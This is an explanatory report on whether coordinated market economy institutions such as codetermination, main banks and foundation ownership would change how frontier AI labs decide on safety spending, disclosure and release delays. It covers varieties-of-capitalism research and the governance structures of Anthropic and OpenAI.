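# Would coordinated market economies govern frontier AI labs differently?

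## What are coordinated and liberal market economies, and what decisions are at stake?

Comparative political economists, who study how economic institutions differ between countries and what effects those differences have, distinguish liberal market economies from coordinated ones. In a liberal market economy, such as the United States, companies deal with investors, staff and each other mainly through competitive markets and formal contracts. In a coordinated market economy, such as Germany or Japan, companies rely more on lasting relationships, on associations, and on negotiation with banks, employees and other companies.

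A frontier lab is a company, or a division of a company, that develops AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best-known labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, started and grew in the liberal market economies of the United States and Britain. A lab with German or Japanese institutions might spend more on safety, tell outsiders more about its risks, or wait longer before a release, but it may do none of these things. No study seems to have tested this directly, so an answer has to draw on theory, research about ordinary companies, the safety records of other industries, and the few AI developers that already have some of these institutional features.

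### Two ways of organising a market economy

The standard account is Hall and Soskice's *An Introduction to Varieties of Capitalism* (2001). Earlier scholars had often compared countries by the strength of the state or of the trade unions, but Hall and Soskice start from the company. They argue that a company does well when it has good relationships with its workers, suppliers, customers and investors, and that each of these relationships poses a coordination problem because both sides would gain from cooperation but either may take advantage of the other.

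They look at five areas. A company must bargain over wages and working conditions. It needs people with the right skills, while workers have to decide which skills are worth learning. It needs finance, and investors want some assurance of a return. It deals with other companies as suppliers, clients and research partners, and risks giving away secrets to them. And it has to persuade its own employees to cooperate and share what they know.

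American companies solve most of these problems through markets and through orders from the top. Senior managers normally control the company alone and can hire and fire with few restrictions. Workers invest in general skills that they can take to another employer. Investors judge a company by its published accounts and share price, and a low share price makes a hostile takeover more likely. Technical knowledge spreads when scientists and engineers change jobs, or when one company sells another a licence.

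In Germany, unions and employers' associations bargain over wages for a whole industry and supervise apprenticeships. For major decisions, top managers need the agreement of a board that includes employees and large shareholders. Companies in the same industry finance research together and agree on technical standards. In Japan, the important networks are families of companies from different industries. Companies cooperate on sensitive matters only within their family and compete hard with others in their own industry, so rivals do not necessarily cooperate in a coordinated economy.

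Hall and Soskice present the two types as the ends of a spectrum. Among the larger members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, they class six as liberal (the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Ireland) and ten as coordinated (Germany, Japan, Switzerland, Austria, the Netherlands, Belgium, Sweden, Norway, Denmark and Finland). They place France, Italy, Spain, Portugal, Greece and Turkey somewhere in between. They do not claim that either type performs better overall.

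Hall and Soskice's boldest claim is about complementarity, which means that the presence of one institution raises the returns from another. For example, long-term employment is easier to offer where finance does not depend on current profits, because a company with patient investors can keep staff through a downturn that would force layoffs at a company that must show a profit every quarter. Hall and Soskice infer that the mix of institutions should not vary randomly across countries. They support this with a chart of employment protection against the size of the stock market, on which liberal and coordinated economies form visibly separate groups. This evidence is thin because it uses only two indicators and the groups are judged by eye. Later researchers have re-examined the inference with better methods.

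### Codetermination, main banks, keiretsu and patient capital

Codetermination is the legal right of employees to take part in company decisions. German employees have representatives on the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers but does not run the business. They also elect works councils, which have the right to be informed and consulted and, on some matters, to withhold consent. Hall and Soskice stress the councils' authority over layoffs and working conditions but do not mention product releases.

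A main bank, or *Hausbank* in German, has a long relationship with a company. It lends to the company, monitors it and often steps in when the company is in trouble. A keiretsu is a group of Japanese companies linked through shareholdings, long-term trade and often a common main bank. Cross-shareholdings are shares that companies own in one another. Germany also had dense networks of them, but these have since thinned out. Patient capital is finance whose providers accept losses or low returns for years without withdrawing or forcing a change of course.

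These arrangements are linked mostly by information. Patient investors do not go by current profits, so they need another way to tell a sound company from a failing one. According to Hall and Soskice, investors in Germany learn about a company's inner workings from its suppliers and clients, cross-shareholdings and industry associations, and a company that misled its partners would lose its good reputation among them. A main bank can gather the same kind of knowledge through years of lending. Cross-shareholdings also keep hostile bidders out, so managers can survive a few bad years and promise workers long careers. Workers then have reason to learn skills that only their own company needs and to tell management what they see on the job, and works councils protect them if management later tries to break that promise. Decisions at the top require consensus, so lenders and partners can put more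 trust in the company because it cannot change course suddenly.

If this is right, a single institution may work differently outside its usual surroundings. Allen (2024), in *New Directions for Corporate Governance*, concludes from the later literature that the influence of each condition depends on the others. A works council in a venture-backed Californian start-up, for example, would lack most of the supports that a German council has.

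The theory also gives a reason for doubt about openness to the public. Patient capital depends on private information that reaches partners, lenders and board members, who can monitor a firm without public disclosure.

### How well real countries fit

Germany is the model coordinated market economy, but it fits the type imperfectly. Hall and Soskice noted in 2001 that the large German banks were selling their industrial shareholdings. *Mapping the business systems of 61 major economies* (Witt, Kabbach de Castro and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 test by Witt and Jackson, who looked for countries with consistent institutions across all five areas. Only six of 22 OECD countries qualified: five liberal economies (Australia, Britain, Canada, Ireland and the United States) and one coordinated economy, Austria. Germany had liberalised so much that it counted as mixed.

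The 2017 results fit the theory better. Witt and colleagues compiled data on the institutions of 61 economies, which accounted for 93.5% of world output in 2013, and used a clustering algorithm to sort them by similarity into nine groups. Two of these groups match Hall and Soskice's lists of liberal and coordinated economies, except that Japan is in a group of its own. Under a different rule for choosing the number of groups, Japan joins the northern European economies.

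The two findings about Germany are compatible because Witt and Jackson looked for consistency in every area, whereas a cluster analysis measures resemblance. Germany can have changed considerably and still resemble Austria and the Netherlands more than it resembles the United States. The remaining groups also matter for AI because they include China and France, which both have well-known AI developers. Witt and colleagues place China with emerging economies such as India and Brazil, and France with southern and central Europe, so what holds for German boards or Japanese banks can't be assumed to hold in either country.

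Some critics doubt that the groups exist. In *Country Clustering in Comparative Political Economy*, Ahlquist and Breunig (2009) used a statistical method that estimates how many groups the data support and how firmly each country belongs to its group. They studied 21 OECD countries between 1980 and 2005 and found that the number of groups and their membership both shifted considerably over time. Apart from a few clear cases, they could not place countries with confidence. They advise against using the labels as variables in statistical work and would keep them as ideal types. Hay (2019), in *Does capitalism (still) come in varieties?*, argues that capitalisms vary without falling into neat varieties, though it is sometimes useful to reason as if they did. Blyth and Schwartz, in *In search of varieties of capitalism*, also ask whether the varieties are real or merely a product of the analysis.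 They prefer research on growth models, which compares countries by what drives demand, such as exports or household consumption. That research may be a better guide to national economies, but it is less helpful for studying who decides inside a company.

The most recent evidence is hard to use because it groups countries by their development potential. Bartha (2024), in *Changes in varieties of capitalism within the OECD between 2010 and 2020*, scored 34 OECD countries in both years on three indices, which cover such things as renewable energy, pension assets and the soundness of banks. Countries were grouped by whether they scored above or below a fixed midpoint on each index, and about half changed group. By 2020 the United States, Britain, Australia and Luxembourg formed an "open market-based" group. Germany shared a group with Canada and Ireland, which Hall and Soskice had called liberal,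 and Japan again stood alone. The United States changed group because one score slipped from 4.1 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale, which isn't evidence that American boards or labour relations changed.

Differences within a country may matter more for frontier labs than differences between countries. Hall and Soskice expect only broad national tendencies, and they allow an exception that closely fits AI. In liberal economies, companies with a strong position in fast-growing markets can worry less about current profits. New high-technology companies can also often raise money from venture capitalists, who monitor them directly and take ownership stakes in return for the risk. An American lab may therefore already have investors who will tolerate years of losses. A company's nationality is also less clear than it was. Allen points to large companies that incorporate in one country and list their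 shares in another, and to asset managers that hold big stakes in many companies and may have too little reason to monitor any one of them. It seems safer to reason about one institution at a time than to predict a lab's conduct from its country.

### Three decisions of a frontier lab

Safety spending is the money, staff time and computing power that a lab devotes to finding and reducing dangers in its models. It covers tests for dangerous capabilities, research on making models do what their developers intend, and protection against theft. The boundary is blurred because work that makes a model follow instructions reliably also makes it a better product, and a lab would pay for that anyway. Institutions are more likely to affect the spending that brings no commercial return.

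Disclosure is what the lab tells others about the risks it knows of, including test results, accidents and near misses. Several developers publish a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them. A lab may inform its board, a regulator, its competitors or the public, and an arrangement that keeps the board well informed may leave the public uninformed.

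Delay means holding back a model that the lab could release, to test it further, fix it or give others time to prepare. Rivals keep working in the meantime, so the lab can fall behind them.

### When a delay pays

The following rule is this report's own illustration, and its figures are invented. A lab delays a release by a month only if

**private share of harm × fall in accident probability × size of harm > value of a month's lead**

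The private share of harm is the part of an accident's damage that falls on those who decide about the release. The left side is what they can expect to save by waiting, and the right side is what they give up.

Suppose an accident would cause $500 billion of harm, and delaying a model's release for another month of work would lower the probability of an accident from 2% to 1.5%. The delay would save society 0.005 × $500 billion = $2.5 billion in expectation. If 20% of the harm would fall on the people who decide when to release the model, the delay would save them only 0.2 × $2.5 billion = $0.5 billion. If a month's lead over competitors is worth $1 billion to them, they will release the model without the delay.

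Whether society loses by this depends on what a month's delay would have cost everyone combined. Much of the $1 billion may be business the lab would lose to a rival by waiting, which is no loss to society as a whole, but users would go without a better model for a month. As long as the total cost is under $2.5 billion, waiting is better for society even though it is worse for the lab.

The lab is not close to the line. With the other figures fixed, any one of these would have to double or halve before it waited:

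| Quantity | In the example | The lab delays if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Private share of harm | 20% | above 40% |
| Fall in accident probability | 0.5 percentage points | above 1 percentage point |
| Value of a month's lead | $1 billion | below $0.5 billion |

Company institutions could affect this calculation in four ways, the first of which is by changing who bears the harm. Limited liability caps the owners' loss at what they have put into the company. A 20% share of $500 billion is $100 billion, which would wipe out many large companies. If the harm were ten times greater, the owners of a $100 billion company would still lose only $100 billion, and their share would drop to 2%. Employees who would lose their jobs and a bank that would lose its loan also bear some of the harm, so giving them a say in the decision raises the private share. But employees also gain from the lead, especially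 if they own stock.

The value of the lead depends on what rivals would do during the month. If the lab's owners also hold shares in a rival, they recover through the rival part of what they lose through the lab. If all the serious competitors waited together, the lab would lose little of its lead.

The effect of patience is less clear because it depends on when gains and losses arrive. The rule treats both as immediate, but suppose the lead pays off at once and the accident, if it happened, would happen in five years. Owners who discount the future at 15% a year would value the $0.5 billion saving at about $0.25 billion today. Owners who discount it at 5% would value it at about $0.39 billion, still far below $1 billion. If the lead also pays off only in five years, through a larger share of the market, patience raises the present value of the lead and the saving in the same proportion,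 so the decision stays the same.

Some evidence suggests that patient companies care about market share. Hall and Soskice cite data from the economist Michael Knetter showing that when their own currency rose, British exporters tended to pass the increase on to foreign customers and protect their profits, while German exporters held their prices, accepted lower returns and kept their customers. A patient lab might similarly accept years of losses to keep competing.

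Finally, the decision depends on what the people making it know about the risk, since they can act only on their own estimate of what a month's work would achieve. Suppose the engineers believe that it would cut the risk by 1.5 percentage points, but the board has not heard from them and assumes 0.5, so it releases without delay. With the engineers' figure, the private saving would be $1.5 billion, and the same selfish calculation would favour delay. Employee directors, works councils and main banks could all bring such knowledge to the board, if they have it and their own interests do not lead them to keep quiet.

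The rule also covers safety spending if the cost of the safety work replaces the value of the lead. It fits disclosure less well, because the benefit to the lab depends on how competitors, customers and regulators react to the news.

### Company institutions and AI law

Countries differ in both their AI law and their company institutions, and a careless comparison would confuse the two. AI law imposes duties on developers because of what they build, such as testing a model, reporting accidents, publishing information or waiting for approval. Company institutions determine who owns, finances and governs the developer. Some of these also rest on statute, most notably German codetermination, but its rules apply in much the same way to companies that don't build AI.

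Law can change the same terms in the delay rule. If a liability law raised the private share of harm from 20% to 50%, the lab in the example would wait, regardless of who sat on its board, because waiting would save it $1.25 billion. A duty to report test results would let more people know about the risk. If the law banned release before an outside inspection, the lab would no longer make the decision itself.

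AI regulation and corporate governance rules are easier to distinguish because they apply to different companies. The European Union's AI Act covers American developers that sell their models in Europe, but it doesn't require them to have employee directors. German rules on board seats and works councils apply according to where a company has its legal seat and its workplaces. The cleanest comparison would therefore be between two developers under the same AI rules but with different owners, boards or lenders. If a German lab waited longer to release a model than an American one, each under its own country's law, it would be unclear whether the supervisory board or the regulator had made the difference.

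## Who controls today's leading AI labs?

At each of the five best-known American developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI), founders or a body with a public mission can keep control even if most of the other investors object. In the textbook liberal market economy, by contrast, thousands of investors each own a small part of a listed company. They elect its directors, and if profits disappoint they can sell their shares to a bidder who will replace the managers. The five developers already have a good deal of protection from the stock market, so German or Japanese institutions would have to offer more than that to make a difference.

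### Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026. It is a public benefit corporation, a US legal form that requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a public purpose in its charter. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first public version of its prospectus, that purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

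Public benefit corporation status allows directors to be careful but hardly obliges them to be. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk's offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other considerations. But *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, points out that outsiders cannot sue such a company for neglecting its purpose, and that courts defer to directors on how to balance that purpose against shareholders' interests.

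Who picks the directors matters more. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven, though one of those four seats needs a further approval. According to the summary of the final prospectus in *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the trust has places for five trustees, who choose their successors by majority vote and serve one-year terms, renewable without limit. They are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic. At the time of the listing, one place was empty, and the four trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a Harvard physicist and Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

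Anthropic's seven founders choose the other three directors. They jointly own a company that holds a single special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters and no claim on profits. The public shareholders split the remaining 49.9%, however many shares Anthropic issues. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares, and that 846.8 million shares make up about 5% of the company. On those figures, the founders together own roughly a tenth of Anthropic. Amazon owns 14.6% and Google 13.4%, but their shares have no vote on general matters.

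A hostile takeover is therefore close to impossible. Someone who bought every public share would still lose every general vote as long as most of the founders agreed with each other. If the founders could not agree, their special share would follow the split among the public votes, and the bidder could win three board seats, but the trust would still have the other four.

These protections can end, however. The founders' share lapses once fewer than three of the seven have remained in their joint company for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date, but the trust can lose its power in other ways. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that, before the listing, a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust and remove the directors it had appointed. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post,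 found no way in the company's charter to override the trust without its consent, and inferred that the mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which was still unpublished in early October. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which examines the prospectus, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees, who hold a special class of shares, join them. Mowshowitz expects the trust to be in charge only once enough founders have left.

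The trust's powers also have an effect only if it uses them. One of its directors resigned in May 2026, and by 7 October the trust had not named a successor. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by the shareholders, and under the rules at the time the chief executive could break a tie.

The trust also does not decide on releases. The prospectus excludes the trustees from daily management and strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*), so they influence safety spending, disclosure and delay mainly through the directors they choose. It isn't clear that the board would decide either. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*) that he had seen no explicit requirement to leave the release of a dangerous model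 to the directors.

### OpenAI

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began as a non-profit. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the corporation but has much more power than a stake of that size would normally bring. Under a memorandum between OpenAI and California's attorney general, the foundation appoints every director and can remove any of them.

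Under the memorandum, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also require changes to safety procedures, and it can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Anthropic's trust has no equally specific power to delay a release.

Ordinarily, though, management decides. Under OpenAI's safety framework, as Stokel-Walker describes it, an internal group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough. To stop a release, the committee would have to learn of a problem, disagree with management and act in time.

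The foundation also has to be independent enough to disagree with the company. Many of its directors also sit on the company's board, and Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, worries that the prospect of profits will dazzle them. Two directors are more separate from the company. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer, so he can hear about plans without sharing responsibility for the company's results.

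The foundation has its own financial interest in OpenAI. If a month's lead over competitors adds $1 billion to OpenAI's value, the foundation's stake gains $260 million, which it could spend on its charitable work. Anthropic's trust would gain nothing from a similar rise in Anthropic's value. But the foundation would also lose money if an accident ruined OpenAI, so its stake gives it a reason to weigh both sides of the delay rule.

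### Google, Meta and SpaceXAI

At the other three companies, founders hold voting control and no separate body is responsible for protecting a mission. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together have just over half of all votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg has about 61% of the votes at Meta through the same kind of shares. Elon Musk controls SpaceXAI, the AI business of SpaceX, through shares that carry extra votes.

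These founders could hold back a model for a year without fear of a takeover, or release it over the objections of every other shareholder. A German supervisory board would restrict them far more than protect them, because they are already protected.

Listing with more than one class of shares has become common in the United States. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of companies that listed there in 2025 had more than one class, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Among technology companies, 15 out of 31 did. The usual view that the stock market tightly constrains American managers fits the country's older companies better than its newer ones.

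### Do American labs already have patient capital?

*The Rise of the Platform Business Model and the Transformation of Twenty-First-Century Capitalism* (Rahman and Thelen, 2019) argues that American technology companies already have patient capital. In its account, the large integrated corporations of the mid-twentieth century gave way to companies that contracted out much of their work to please shareholders who wanted quick returns. Platform companies such as Amazon and Uber then found investors who accepted years of losses because they hoped these companies would dominate their markets. Founders kept control, and low prices and convenience made consumers their allies against regulators.

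The argument predates the current AI labs but fits them well. According to Zinner, Anthropic expected to net about $117 billion from its listing and a simultaneous private share sale, although the buyers got little or no say in how the company is run. It had committed to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing, with $70.7 billion due within twelve months. Its investors have not yet had to tolerate large cash losses. Mowshowitz calculates that before the listing Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Investors will need more patience if revenue falls short while the computing bills continue.

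Rahman and Thelen's account also raises a problem for anyone who expects patience to make a lab safer. In the earlier example, waiting for a month would save the decision-makers $0.5 billion in expected harm, five years from now. Suppose that the lead they give up would pay off only after ten years, when one company dominates the market, and would then be worth $0.8 billion. The choice now depends on how heavily they discount the future:

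| Yearly discount rate | Value today of the harm avoided | Value today of the lead | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% (impatient) | $0.25 billion | $0.20 billion | Wait |
| 5% (patient) | $0.39 billion | $0.49 billion | Release |

In this case, only the impatient owners wait, because market dominance comes later than the accident. If the accident came later, patience would favor waiting. Patient capital makes a lab more careful only if the harm comes after the rewards of winning.

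The claim that coordinated economies would add patience is partly right. American investors tolerate losses at companies that might become enormously profitable, while a German main bank or family owner may stay with a company that will only ever earn ordinary returns. This could matter if a lab had to give up its chance of dominating the market to be safe, since investors who came for that chance might leave. It could also matter after a crash in AI shares, when labs would be short of money and might cut safety work first. The difference is probably small in a boom, when almost any leading lab can raise money.

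### Foundation-owned companies in Denmark and Germany

The closest European counterparts to Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation are the foundations that control large companies in Denmark and Germany. A foundation-owned company is a business controlled by a foundation that has a stated purpose and no private owners. The Carlsberg Foundation, which the brewer J. C. Jacobsen set up in 1876, supports science and controls the Carlsberg brewery. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the drug maker Novo Nordisk. In Germany, the physicist Ernst Abbe created the Carl Zeiss Foundation in 1889. It owns the optics company Zeiss, and its statutes forbid it to sell the shares.

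| Guardian | Share of the capital | Power over the company |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust (Anthropic) | None | Elects four of seven directors |
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | Appoints and removes all directors |
| Novo Nordisk Foundation | About 28% | About three-quarters of the votes |
| Carlsberg Foundation | About 30% | About three-quarters of the votes |
| Robert Bosch Foundation | About 94% | No votes; a separate trust company has 93% |
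| Carl Zeiss Foundation | 100% | All votes |

OpenAI's arrangement closely resembles Novo Nordisk's, in which a foundation owns about a quarter of the company and holds most of the votes. Anthropic's is closer to that of Bosch, the German engineering group, where the charitable foundation receives most of the dividends and a small trust company with almost no financial stake casts most of the votes.

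Most research on foundation-owned companies comes from Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, and his co-authors. Economic theory gives a reason to expect these companies to perform poorly, because a foundation has no owner who would profit from the company's success and therefore monitor its managers. Thomsen (1996), in *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance*, studied the 300 largest Danish companies between 1982 and 1992 and found that the foundation-owned ones performed no worse than family-owned or widely held ones. Thomsen and Rose (2004), in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, found similar results for companies listed on the Copenhagen stock exchange, whether they measured risk-adjusted share returns, accounting profits or market value.

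The clearest differences are in stability. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) found that Danish foundations keep their companies longer than other owners do, and that these companies replace managers less often and borrow less. Supporters of foundation ownership often say, citing this line of research, that about 60% of foundation-owned companies survive for 40 years, compared with about 10% of other companies.

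That gap probably overstates how much foundation ownership helps companies survive. Founders tend to give a company to a foundation after it has succeeded, so many weak companies fail before they could become foundation-owned. If ordinary companies fail at a constant rate and 10% of them reach the age of 40, then 32% of those that reach 20 also reach 40. If the typical founder hands over a company when it is 20 years old, the fair comparison would be 60% with 32%. The remaining difference would still be large, but part of it might reflect the kind of founder who chooses a foundation.

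The evidence about risk is also limited. Thomsen's studies measure profits, borrowing, management turnover and survival. They don't measure harm to outsiders, which the case for a guardian of AI safety depends on. Low debt protects a company against bankruptcy, and a company that wants to survive has reason to avoid an accident that would destroy it. But a developer with no debt could still release a dangerous model, and most of the harm might fall on other people.

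The purposes differ too. Danish and German foundations usually aim to keep the company going and to fund science or other good causes, and both aims benefit from commercial success. Such an owner can be impatient. In 2025, when Novo Nordisk was losing ground to its American rival Eli Lilly in weight-loss drugs, its foundation wanted to renew the board faster and more thoroughly than the directors would accept. The chairman and six other directors left, and the foundation's own chairman took over. An AI lab's foundation with the same outlook might well push the lab to release models earlier.

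Research on how foundations should be organised has a similar limit. In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, Hansmann and Thomsen (2013) studied 113 foundation-owned Danish companies between 2003 and 2008 and found that companies did better financially when the foundation's board was more clearly separate from their management. They suggest that directors at some distance come to see themselves as the company's owners and judge its results objectively. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* treats such separation as a protection against the profit motive, but the Danish results suggest it may simply make a foundation a more demanding owner. Anthropic, whose trustees are separate from its board, would be better organised than OpenAI by this standard, but not necessarily more cautious.

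### Do guardians of a mission give way to commercial pressure?

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of companies to lose their social commitments over time. It can happen even if most shareholders have good intentions. Suppose a bidder wants to make a company more profitable by making it more harmful, and offers a shareholder $1,000 more than her shares are worth. She would give up $50,000 to prevent the harm, so she would refuse if the decision were hers alone. But if her shares have only a one in 10,000 chance of deciding the outcome, refusing is worth only $5 to her on average, so she sells. The other shareholders reason the same way, and the bidder wins. Directors who see this coming may adopt the harmful strategy themselves to keep their jobs.

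Takeovers pose little threat to the five leading labs, for the reasons above. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* therefore attributes the pressure on them to "superstakeholders", meaning employees and suppliers whom a lab cannot do without and who also own a stake in its profits. A structure that weakens ordinary shareholders leaves these groups as strong as before. The chapter's main evidence comes from OpenAI in November 2023, when the non-profit's board dismissed Altman and had to take him back within days under pressure from staff and from Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Most of the directors who had dismissed him then left.

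Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, and his co-author Idan Reiter draw a comparison with the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Unilever bought the company in 2000 and agreed that independent directors, who chose their own successors, could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 these directors refused to renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several American states sold pension fund holdings in Unilever. Unilever gave the Israeli company permanent rights to the brand in 2022 and later separated from its ice cream business. The directors cost investors money and brought about the opposite of what they wanted. As Gioino reports, Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI, where the board tried to remove Altman and lost its safety-minded members instead.

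Neither case proves that guardians must fail. An independent review attributed Altman's dismissal from OpenAI to a breakdown of trust between him and the board, not to concerns about safety, so it was not a clear contest between caution and profit. The cause of Unilever's losses is also hard to identify. Its shares fell by more than a fifth in the six months after the directors' announcement, but in the last days of that period investors learned of its unpopular bid for the consumer health business of the drug maker GSK.

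Fried and Reiter also work with very few cases, counting only three businesses that have ever given a guardian power over investors: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. The Danish foundations raise a natural objection. Novo Nordisk's outside investors own more than 70% of the capital and cannot outvote the foundation, yet the company has prospered for decades. The best answer is probably that Danish foundations rarely want anything that costs investors much. A guardian whose mission is to hold back the company's most valuable product has a harder job, and the Danish record is little evidence of whether it could succeed.

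Fried argued in June 2026 that Anthropic's design is more workable than OpenAI's because investors could dissolve the trust if enough of them agreed. He expects trustees who know this to push the company in their direction without going too far. If he is right, such a trust could obtain short delays and modest safety budgets, but the trustees would back down when a delay became very expensive. In the earlier example, a month's delay was good for society as long as it cost less than $2.5 billion in total, but trustees who feared dissolution might give up well before the cost reached that level.

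Investors have no vote over OpenAI's foundation, but Fried doubts that it will stay independent. Altman selected the current board, and if the structure threatened to lower the share price at a stock market listing, OpenAI could ask the attorneys general to relax their conditions.

Those who oversee the labs also need supervision. Anthropic's lawyers have said that the company and its large, long-standing shareholders can sue to enforce the trust's terms. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* observes that such shareholders might sue trustees who damaged the company's profits, but would be unlikely to sue trustees who allowed a profitable but unsafe release. In Denmark, a public authority supervises the foundations that own businesses and can remove board members who neglect their duties. California's attorney general has a partly similar role at OpenAI and, unlike a shareholder, could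 object that the foundation had been too lenient.

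## Can a coordinated market economy produce a frontier lab?

By December 2026 no company from a coordinated market economy had built an AI model that matched the best American ones. Japan is making a serious attempt. In July 2026 Noetra, a company with 44 Japanese investors and heavy state support, began full-scale work on a model for robots. But it has little money by American standards, and its own computing centre won't open until 2028.

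There are two main theories about gaps of this kind. Hall and Soskice think that coordinated institutions suit small improvements better than new inventions. In a later economic model, gentler economies have little need to lead because they can use what the leader invents. If either theory is right, a German or Japanese lab will usually trail the frontier, and it may then act cautiously for reasons unrelated to its board or its bank.

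### Why coordinated economies might fall behind

Hall and Soskice distinguish radical innovation, which produces entirely new goods or transforms how companies make them, from incremental innovation, which improves existing products and processes in small steps. They expect liberal economies to do better at radical innovation and coordinated economies at incremental innovation. They count software, semiconductors and biotechnology among the radical fields, and machine tools and consumer durables among the incremental ones.

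Coordinated economies owe their advantage largely to skilled workers with secure jobs. As Lorenz explains in *Do Labour Markets and Educational and Training Systems Shape Innovation Style?*, such workers can safely suggest improvements that might change their own work. A company trying to build something entirely new has different needs, beginning with money its backers can afford to lose.

Suppose a start-up needs $100 million for a project that has a 10% chance of being worth $2 billion and is otherwise worthless. An investor who provides all the money in return for all the shares can expect $200 million on average. A bank that lends the same sum at 10% interest receives $110 million if the project succeeds and nothing if it fails, so it can expect only $11 million. The bank should refuse, even if it can wait years for repayment. Venture capitalists routinely make such investments, and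 a large stock market lets them sell their shares when one succeeds. A coordinated economy may therefore have plenty of long-term finance but little for projects with a small chance of a very large return.

The company also has to hire people who already know the new field. Where jobs last for decades and dismissals are expensive, fewer such people are looking for work, and hiring them is a bigger commitment, than in the United States. A US company can also get new technology by buying another company that has it.

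Germany's industry-wide wage bargains also make hiring harder, because they set similar pay for similar skills and so one company can't easily lure workers from another. Hall and Soskice see this as an advantage for companies that train their own staff, but it would handicap a new lab that needs to hire from other companies. Finally, a German chief executive would have to negotiate a change of direction that an American one can order.

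For an AI lab, the argument about finance is the most convincing. The argument about pay is weaker because German wage agreements set minimums, usually leave out the best-paid specialists, and don't stop a start-up from giving its researchers shares. Companies can also look abroad for what their own country lacks. Lorenz cites work by Herrmann and by Lange on German biotechnology companies, which hired scientists and raised money on international markets and did better at discovering new treatments than the theory predicts.

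Frontier AI may also no longer be radical in this sense. The first large language models were a new kind of product, but later generations have come largely from more computing power, better data and many small technical improvements. Coordinated economies ought to be good at that sort of engineering, provided they can pay for the computers.

### What the patents show

Hall and Soskice supported their claim with patent data from the United States and Germany for 1983–84 and 1993–94. They compared each technical field's share of a country's patents with its share of the world's. A country counted as specialised in semiconductors if, for example, they made up 6% of its patents and 4% of the world's. The United States tended to specialise in fields with radical innovation and Germany in fields with incremental innovation.

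That comparison used only two of the sixteen countries the theory covers. Taylor (2004), in *Empirical Evidence Against Varieties of Capitalism's Theory of Technological Innovation*, repeated it with all six liberal and all ten coordinated economies, and the pattern largely did not hold. In 1983–84 the liberal economies were more specialised in three supposedly incremental fields (mechanical elements, basic materials and polymers), while the coordinated economies were more specialised in two radical ones (new materials and audiovisual technology). The United States was an outlier, and the theory had much less predictive power without it.

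Sorting patents by field treats every semiconductor patent as radical and every machine-tool patent as incremental. Akkermans, Castaldi and Los (2009), in *Do 'liberal market economies' really innovate more radically than 'coordinated market economies'?*, instead measured the inventions themselves in several ways. One measure counts how often later patents cite an invention, since a radical invention should lead to many others. According to Lorenz, they found that among the liberal economies only the United States and Ireland systematically leaned towards radical innovation. In four of the eight industries examined closely, the coordinated economies leaned towards it more than the liberal ones did.

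Akkermans and colleagues conclude that the theory fails as a general rule but holds for a substantial number of industries and for one important dimension of radicality. In an earlier working paper, Akkermans, Castaldi and Los (2007) rejected it more firmly, using patent citations across manufacturing. Whether the theory holds evidently depends on the industry and the measure, and none of this work covers modern AI models.

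Lorenz tests individual institutions instead of country types, using a 2007 survey of 5,036 companies in the European Union. He calls a company a lead innovator if it develops new or significantly improved products and does its own research continuously. Lead innovators made up 44% of the companies in Finland, 31% in Denmark and 29% in Germany, compared with 25% in Ireland and 24% in Britain. Austria and Belgium, also coordinated economies, had smaller shares than Britain. Most countries contributed only about 200 companies, and the measure reflects a company's own effort more than how radical its products are.

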